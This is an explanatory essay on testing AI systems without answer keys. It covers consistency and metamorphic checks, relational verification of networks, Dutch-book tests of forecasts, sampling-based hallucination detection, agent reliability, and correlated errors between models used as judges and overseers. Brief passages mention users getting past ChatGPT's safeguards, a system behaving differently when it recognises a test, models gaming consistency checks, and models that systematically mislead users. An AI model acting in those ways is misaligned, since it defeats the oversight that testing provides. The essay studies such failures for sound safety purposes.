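A specification for an adder fits on one line, but nobody can write a comparable one for recognising pedestrians. It would have to define which images show a pedestrian, including hard cases such as people in costume, half hidden by parked cars or on advertising posters. Developers train a network on labelled images, but the labels give the right answer only for those images. Open-ended language is harder still, because a question such as how to prepare for an interview has many good answers and people disagree about which answers are good.

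People can often tell how two of a model's answers should be related, even when they don't know what either answer should be. For example, slightly darkening a photograph does not add or remove a pedestrian, so a network that detects a pedestrian in only one of the two versions has made a mistake.

Software researchers proposed this approach in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation links a known change in the input to a known effect on the output. For example, the sine of 40° equals the sine of 140°, so a tester can check a sine program by comparing its results for the two angles, without knowing the correct value. The QED variant that multiplies a duplicate's inputs by 5 also relies on such a relation.

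Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a check as a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. People must be able to verify both, and whenever the inputs satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q. A model f passes if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A consistency property states that if a set of inputs meets one condition, the correct answers must meet another. If the inputs meet the first condition and the model's answers break the second, at least one answer is wrong. Repeating an unchanged question is the special case in which the inputs are identical and the answers must be identical too.

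### Changes that should not matter

Chess engines play better than any human, so people cannot reliably grade an engine's evaluation of a single position. But under the rules of chess, some changes to a position should leave the evaluation exactly the same. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
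|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at zero. Letting the engine search eight times as many continuations reduced failures only three- to sevenfold. When the researchers searched for failures with a genetic algorithm instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many large discrepancies.

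A targeted search also made a difference in their legal tests, where a small language model predicted whether the facts of a case amounted to a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

### Joining two copies of a network

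Testing can find a violating pair of inputs but cannot show that none exists. For small networks, a verifier can prove that no such pair exists by joining two copies of the network, much as self-composition does for processors. The usual property is global robustness, which requires the outputs to differ by at most δ whenever each input number differs by at most ε between the copies. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) treats fairness as the same kind of property, since fairness also requires similar inputs to give similar results.

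Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate their method with a tiny network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its output is

relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂),

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose that each input may differ by up to 0.1 between the copies, and that the outputs may differ by no more than 0.25. A simple verifier could proceed as follows:

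1. Call the differences between the copies' inputs d₁ and d₂. Each lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so relu leaves it unchanged. The first term differs by d₁ + d₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. x₁ − x₂ differs by d₁ − d₂, which has the same range. Relu can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge or reverse it, so the second term also differs by at most 0.2.
4. Adding the two ranges gives a possible difference of 0.4, so the verifier reports a violation.

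This is a false alarm, because the two terms cannot both reach their extremes in the same direction. The verifier can show this by splitting the problem by the sign of d₁ − d₂. If d₁ − d₂ is positive or zero, the second term's difference lies between 0 and d₁ − d₂, so the output's difference lies between d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁. If d₁ − d₂ is negative, the same limits apply in the opposite order. Neither limit can exceed 0.2 in size, so the network meets the requirement for every pair of inputs.

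*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SABRE, a verifier that splits problems in this way. SABRE estimates which difference between the copies is most worth splitting, then repeats the process on the parts. On 817 problems, it solved more cases and was faster than methods that split on the values within a single copy. It still approximates, so it can raise false alarms, but an engineer can check any reported violation by running the pair through the real network. Fukuda and colleagues call such methods sound but incomplete. "Sound" here means that the verifier never approves a faulty network, whereas a sound check on a chip never reports a false fault.

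Athavale and colleagues report that earlier verifiers of confidence-based global robustness could handle networks with about 15 hidden units. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with a layer of 500 units or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. They tested it on networks including one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. Language models are far larger, so engineers can only test them on samples.

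Global robustness also needs a careful definition for classifiers. A network that assigns more than one label must switch labels somewhere, so two almost identical images on either side of that boundary will break a rule that small changes never alter the label. Earlier work therefore required only that a small change never alter a confident classification. Athavale and colleagues found that even this could fail for networks that seemed secure, so they count a violation only when both classifications are confident and different. Their version allows a small change to turn a confident correct answer into an unconfident wrong one, which is acceptable if a person reviews the unconfident answers.

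### When the altered input deserves another answer

An invariance check is sound only if the change to the input should not affect the answer. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, give the example of a handwritten 0 that a verifier altered until the network read it as a 6. The verifier correctly reported a broken rule, but the network's answer was reasonable because the altered digit does look like a 6.

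To measure how often this happens, the researchers used a verifier that starts from one image and searches for a small change that alters the network's label. It found 695 such changes on a network for handwritten digits. Nine other classifiers then labelled the altered images, and the researchers accepted any label that at least three of them gave. By this standard, 48 of the 695 (6.9%) were false alarms. When the researchers examined the images themselves, they found that 13 of the 48 were real errors and 44 of the other 647 were false alarms. That makes 79 false alarms (11.4%), although the paper reports 12.86%. On a network for colour photographs, the corresponding count was 35 of 615 (5.7%).

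The researchers then set the verifier to ignore any change that produced a label the other classifiers rated as plausible for the original image. On the digit network, this reduced false alarms to 22 of 682. But this method requires a list of acceptable answers for every image, the kind of partial specification that metamorphic testing was meant to avoid. The quality of the list also depends on the classifiers that produce it.

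### More of a factor, and never a lower score

Order relations require an output to move in one direction, or stay the same, when one input increases. In Fluri and colleagues' bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For each suspect, the researchers created ten altered criminal records that were clearly better or worse than the original and left the other details unchanged. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

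A verifier can also use two joined copies to prove that raising one input never lowers the output. It gives the second copy a higher value for that input, keeps the other inputs equal, and searches for a case where the second copy's output is lower. In the tiny network above, raising x₂ by some amount d raises the first term by d and lowers the second by at most d, so the output never falls, whatever the starting values.

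Some ordering rules hold by definition. The men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower, so a forecast for 2036 should not be slower than one for 2032. GPT-4 strongly violated rules of this kind on 16% of 50 questions about records and running totals, compared with 42% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Other ordering rules depend on a judgement about the subject. Most people would agree that an extra felony should not help a suspect get bail. But it is false that more of a medicine never makes a patient worse, and a tester who adopted that rule would report correct answers as errors.

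### Forecasts that must fit together

A model's probability estimates on any subject can be checked against the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 that an event will happen and, when asked separately, 0.45 that it will not. The two should sum to 1 but sum to 1.15, so at least one is wrong.

The error can be measured as a guaranteed betting loss. If one ticket pays 1 when the event happens and another pays 1 when it does not, a trader who buys both at the model's probabilities pays 1.15. Exactly one ticket wins, so the trader receives 1 and loses 0.15 to the seller whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities.

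The Dutch book does not show which forecast is wrong. If the true probability is 0.70, the second answer should have been 0.30. If it is 0.55, the first answer is wrong, and if it is any other value, both are.

Checking that two forecasts add up to 1 is sound only if the questions are exact opposites. "Will candidate A win?" and "Will someone other than A win?" are not, because the election might be cancelled. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 would be contradictory, since the two events cannot both happen, but forecasts of 0.50 and 0.48 could be correct. A paraphrase may also describe a slightly different event from the original question.

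Fluri and colleagues ran four such tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Apart from the rule about records, they tested negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule requires two ways of calculating the probability that A and B both happen to agree:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The rate for Bayes' rule differed less, at 58.8% for GPT-4 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These figures exaggerate the contrast between the two rules. The researchers set the same limit of 0.2 for both but took the square root of the gap for Bayes' rule, so a gap of only 0.04 counted as a strong violation of that rule.

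*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores violations of ten rules on a common scale, the guaranteed profit a trader could make from each violation. The calculation uses a market in which errors near 0 and 1 matter more. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation miss the required total of 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The first pair scores more than five times worse, because the 0.89 forecast implies 0.11 for the negation, eleven times the 0.01 given. The researchers counted a violation as a failure if it was at least about as bad as the 0.5 and 0.6 pair. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from forecasting websites and 52% on questions drawn from news articles. A language model wrote the related questions and another call to a model screened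 them, so a few failures may have come from badly matched questions.

### Guaranteed profits against newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model received 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall within a given range. The 14 questions for each stock covered four ranges and their combinations, and each question was asked in a separate session. In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833.

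A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under fixed limits, then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. The program uses all 14 answers together, so it finds every contradiction among them, including those that a list of rules does not cover. The profit per unit staked also equals the smallest amount by which each answer must be allowed to change to make the whole set consistent. For the forecasts of 0.70 and 0.45, this amount is 0.075, because lowering them to 0.625 and 0.375 makes them consistent.

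All 15 models allowed a profit on average, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 is as bad as giving an event and its negation probabilities that sum to 1.4. In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts on 95% of questions, so repeating the questions would have revealed little of its inconsistency. When it answered all 14 questions in one session, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

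Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant remarks to the questions, such as that the user had drunk coffee or had a phone battery at 70%, increased the inconsistency, in some cases by a factor of ten. One of their remarks, that the user felt optimistic about the stock, might carry some information, so an invariance check that compared answers with and without it could raise a false alarm. The Dutch-book check avoids this problem because it tests whether the model's probabilities fit together, which they should do whatever the model infers from the user's mood.

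*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favourable results, with most of the models it tested doing very well on two measures of consistency among the possible outcomes of one event. For example, a model should not rate a bitcoin price above $220,000 as more likely than one above $200,000. These relations are simpler than those Andrews and Sarkar tested, and they may have been easier to satisfy if the models saw the outcomes side by side.

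### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly consistent. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Consistency is therefore a useful sign of accuracy only if the two are correlated in real models.

More consistent models are, to some extent, also more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found that ranking 15 models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the relationship depended on the consistency rule. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation with accuracy was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites. For negation on news questions, it was −0.36, so more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. They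 note that part of the overall relationship arises because better models do better at both.

Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. If it gives a probability of 0.70 that an event will happen and 0.45 that it will not, changing these to 0.625 and 0.375 makes them consistent. The average squared error of the pair falls from 0.146 to 0.141 if the event happens, and from 0.396 to 0.391 if it does not. But if the event happens, the forecast that it will happen is less accurate than before. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its answers in a similar way. It became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

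Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used the reasoning behind each forecast to improve both consistency and accuracy. They generated related questions for each original question, had a GPT-5.1 forecaster answer all of them, and trained a smaller model to reconcile the answers after reading the forecaster's reasoning. Inconsistency fell by 82–90%, and the average squared error on the test questions fell by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. Two simpler methods removed all measured inconsistencies. One mathematically adjusted the forecasts to be consistent and reduced the error by 2.8%, while the other used a language model without the special training and increased the error by 4%.

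Training on forecasting alone can also have mixed effects. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), it reduced a small model's violations by 15% overall but made its negation errors 46% worse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing models for inconsistency during training. This may help, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better. Developers who train on one set of consistency relations would need to test on different ones.

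### The case for explicit specifications

A model passes every paraphrase check if it gives the same dangerous instructions however a user words the request. This counts as a failure only if someone has specified what the model must not do.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems capable of serious harm need such specifications, along with stronger evidence than tests can provide. Testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently, and conditions may change after the test. These criticisms apply equally to consistency tests on samples.

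One proposal for verifying AI systems has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least bounds the probability of a violation. Specifying effects on the surroundings can make some specifications easier to write. For example, an engineer can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object on the road without having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can do.

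The world model is then the difficult part, because the verifier can't prove anything about the car without a description of how people and vehicles move and how a street scene becomes a camera image. Critics object that a proof covers only what is in this description, so a proof based on a model that omits black ice doesn't cover driving on it. A very cautious model could allow other drivers to do anything, but then a collision is always possible and the verifier constantly reports false alarms. Critics also doubt that anyone can model the most important threats. For instance, whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it.

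Defenders reply that useful guarantees can be much narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse a fixed list of dangerous sequences does not require simulating the human body. That goal is realistic, but the guarantee does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to get right, and suggest using several at once or learning a range of them from data. They also allow estimates of risk where a proof is not feasible.

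Consistency checks could contribute to this approach if the world model is learned. The model's probabilities must obey the laws of probability, like any other forecaster's, so a Dutch book against them would show that the verifier was relying on a faulty description of the world.

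## Does agreement between runs or models show that an answer is right?

The simplest consistency check on a language model is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words. If the question has one right answer and two runs disagree, at least one run is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every run.

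### Voting over sampled answers

Repeated sampling can improve answers as well as test them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. Give the model a few worked examples, followed by the new question.
2. Sample 40 solutions at random, each with its reasoning written out.
3. Take the final answer from each solution, ignore the reasoning, and choose the most common answer.

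On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, PaLM-540B answered 56.5% correctly with a single solution and 74.4% with voting. UL2-20B, the smallest of the four models tested, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

The method relies on the hypothesis that correct reasoning leads to the same final answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can then succeed even when most runs are wrong. If 12 of 40 runs give the right answer and the other 28 split evenly among seven wrong answers, the right answer wins with 12 votes against four for each of the others.

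Weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM-540B assigned to the solution did not improve accuracy, which was 74.1% with weighting. Wang and colleagues found that the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong. How often an answer recurred was therefore a better guide to whether it was right than the model's confidence in any one solution.

Even with voting, PaLM-540B got about a quarter of the problems wrong. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, samples beyond about 40 add little. On most of the problems the model got wrong, its most common answer was presumably a wrong one, so more samples would only have confirmed it.

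### What five matching answers are worth

Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering any question correctly, independently in each run. At least three of five runs are right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five runs are right. With more runs, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1.

A model that scores 70% on a test may answer 70% of the questions correctly every time and give the same wrong answer every time on the other 30%, rather than having a 70% chance of being right on each question. Five runs would then agree on every question, including those they get wrong, and voting would leave the accuracy at 70%.

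The table compares these two models with one that falls between them. All three answer yes-or-no questions and are right 70% of the time in a single run.

| Chance of a right answer in each run | Majority of five is right | All five runs agree | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| 1 on half the questions, 0.4 on the rest | 66% | 54% | 93% |
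| 1 on 70% of the questions, 0 on the rest | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Voting makes the second model less accurate, because on half the questions it is more likely to be wrong than right. Agreement among all the runs is strong evidence that the first model's answer is right, but it is no evidence that the third model's is. A developer without an answer key could not use the rate of agreement to tell the third model from one that is always right.

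### Flagging claims that change between samples

Voting requires short answers that software can count. For longer texts, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence against other texts that the same model writes in response to the same prompt. A model that has learned a person's birthplace should name the same town each time, while a made-up birthplace will probably differ from text to text.

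In one version of the check, the software samples 20 more texts and asks a language model whether each one supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If 18 of the 20 texts don't support the sentence, it scores 0.9 and is probably invented.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found that 27% of the sentences were accurate, 33% contained some false information, and 40% were entirely made up. On a standard measure of how well a method picks out inaccurate sentences, random guessing scored 73 out of 100 and GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 83. The researchers report that comparing samples did considerably better than methods based on these probabilities. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts, since one sentence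 may combine true and false claims.

Results on GPT-3 do not transfer directly to models that make fewer mistakes. Suppose a check flags 80% of inaccurate sentences and 20% of accurate ones. If 73% of the sentences are inaccurate, as in GPT-3's passages, 92% of the flags are correct. If 5% are inaccurate, only 17% of the flags are correct.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They aim to detect confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For instance, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes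 a different one.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes the common explanation that models confabulate because training rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance.

The check has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question from the same model.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group. Another language model judges whether each of the two answers implies the other, given the question. If so, they have the same meaning and belong together. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
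4. Estimate the probability P(c) of each meaning c. The simplest estimate is the share of the ten answers in that group.
5. Calculate the semantic entropy, adding up over all the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in one group because they mean the same thing. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. If all ten have different meanings, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. A high value is a sign that the model may be confabulating.

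Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models, using 400 test questions from each of five question sets. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning achieved 69%. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether its main answer was true achieved 70%. Asking the model worked better as model size increased, so it may be more competitive on larger models.

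The grouping step can also cause false alarms. In some runs, a model said that a broadcaster launched its digital service on 1 October 1998, and in others it gave only the year. The software put these answers in different groups and reported a likely confabulation, although both were true. Comparing samples is therefore sound only if the question has a single right answer and the software groups the answers correctly.

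Comparing a model's answers across runs cannot find errors that the model makes consistently, such as repeating a common misconception from its training data. It also does not address models that systematically mislead their users, since such a model could give the same false answer every time.

The models in these tests date from 2023. If newer models make fewer arbitrary mistakes, more of their errors will be consistent, and comparing samples will find a smaller share of the errors. Andrews and Sarkar's forecasting tests are some evidence for this, since repeating the questions would have revealed little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency.

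### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Agents are less repeatable because a different choice early in a task can change everything that follows. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in them.

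They set the temperature to zero where they could, so that variation would come from sources such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The overall score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The formula treats success and failure alike, so five failures also score 1. An agent that succeeded or failed at random on every task would score about 0.2 on average, because its five runs on some tasks would mostly agree by chance.

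Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order. A combined reliability score, which also covered changes in wording, technical failures and the accuracy of agents' confidence, improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily.

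These results come from two benchmarks, each using only one way of connecting the models to tools. The researchers also note that temperature zero may make agents look more repeatable than they are in practice, since some tasks need a higher temperature for the best accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues value consistency because it makes failures easier to manage. An agent that completes the same 60% of tasks every time is safer to deploy than one with a 60% chance of completing each task, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. But the second agent's failures are easier to detect, because they show up as differences between runs, while the first agent's may not.

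Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time. Comparing the runs' answers might still have exposed these failures, because the consistency score is based only on whether each run succeeded, and five failed runs may have given five different answers.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A different program or model might not make the same mistakes. N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), is based on this idea. Several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority result.

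The method can be expected to give large gains only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

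Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

Some pairs of versions offered almost no protection. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a version from the University of California at Irvine also failed on all 323. Independent versions with the same failure rates would be expected to fail together less than once in a million tests.

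The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from a flaw in the specification.

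### Why separate work produces shared failures

The programmers did not need to copy each other to fail on the same tests. It was enough that some inputs were harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a newly written version has a 0.1 chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If two such versions failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of 0.001², or one in a million. But both have trouble with the same 1% of inputs, so they fail together at a rate of

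0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

which is a hundred times higher.

This holds more generally. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the rate at which the versions would fail together if they failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than that.

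The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when questionnaires asked which parts had been hardest, which fits this explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may remove one person's slips more easily than widespread misconceptions, leaving mostly shared faults behind. About half of the faults they found involved two or more versions.

The experiment was limited in that most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had only about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. In the original paper, they rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but only for this one problem. They warned that such systems may be less reliable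 than the usual calculation predicts, but did not conclude that the method never works.

Shape of Code reports that interest in the method has revived because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply. But if a single model writes all the versions, its systematic errors are another possible cause of shared faults.

### Language models that share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models from different companies make different mistakes. They used the answers that hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly.

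| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models that are both wrong can choose the same answer more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The cause of this agreement matters little for error detection, because comparing the models' answers misses any wrong answer that both give.

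Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some pairs gave almost identical wrong answers for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

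Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all questions, including those that only one model gets wrong. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the highest possible value. The researchers calculate the observed agreement from the probabilities each model gives to every option. If only a model's choices are known, they assign the chosen option a probability of 1.

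For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. When both were wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, so chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they actually agree on 79.2% of the questions, κ is (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.4.

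Goel and colleagues report that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. They warn that people may rely more on AI systems to check each other just as those systems become more likely to make the same mistakes.

Shared errors already distort a common check in which one language model judges another's answers. In the same study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions without seeing an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because accurate models resemble each other, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

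One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it shares the model's mistake, and can mark a better model's right answer as wrong because the judge itself is mistaken about the question.

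### What a second model still catches

Comparing answers is still useful when errors are correlated, but less so. In the example with κ = 0.4, suppose both models give a wrong answer to the same 12% of the questions, and their wrong answers match on 60% of those, as they did for the average pair on Helm. The table compares this pair with two independent models and with one model run twice that gives the same answers both times. Each model is right on 80% of the questions.

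| Second answer comes from | Share of the first model's errors that produce a mismatch | Share of matching answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| An independent model | 93% | 98% |
| A model with correlated errors | 64% | 91% |
| The same model, which repeats every answer | 0% | 80% |

The correlated model still exposes almost two-thirds of the errors. The 12% figure is invented for the example, and developers would have to measure the real overlap on questions with known answers.

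The experiment with 27 programs also supports partial diversity. Only about a fifth of individual versions' failures occurred on tests that another version also failed. Comparing the failing version with any of the other 26 would have revealed the rest, although a single poor version produced half of all the failures. Even when two versions failed the same test, their outputs could have differed, because each program had to return 241 results and the two did not necessarily get the same ones wrong.

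Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models improved more on tasks where they differed more from the weaker ones. They attribute this to differences in what the models had learned.

### Diverse components in a safety argument

Engineers who build critical systems often have to show that a failure is extremely unlikely. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million uses takes about 300 million tests without a failure. Using two diverse components seems to require far fewer tests. Showing that each component fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes only about 30,000 tests per component, and multiplying the two rates gives one in 100 million.

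Multiplying the components' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, which the tests do not establish. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify this assumption for systems that must be extremely reliable, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiment. If one failure in ten affects both components identically, adding the second component makes undetected failures only about ten times rarer, or one in 100,000 uses.

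A developer can make a more modest claim by measuring how many of one model's errors a second model exposes. If the second model exposes 64% of them on a large set of labelled questions, the developer can claim that it will expose roughly the same share on similar questions in use. The claim becomes weaker when the questions change or when the developer updates either model, since newer and more accurate models may share more errors.

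The argument also depends on what happens after a mismatch. Knight and Leveson describe two systems with a safe response. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, leaving backup procedures for landing the aircraft. Swedish railways turned the signals red when two programs disagreed. A chatbot can withhold an answer or pass the question to a person, but an agent may not be able to undo a payment, so the comparison has to come before the action.

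Knight and Leveson add that hardware designers look for ways in which all copies of a component could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the components different. A developer who uses language models can start by choosing pairs that share few errors on labelled questions, instead of assuming that models from different companies will make different errors. For some tasks, a different kind of checker may be better. A calculator that redoes the arithmetic in a model's answer shares no training data with the model, although it won't detect whether the model has misread the question.
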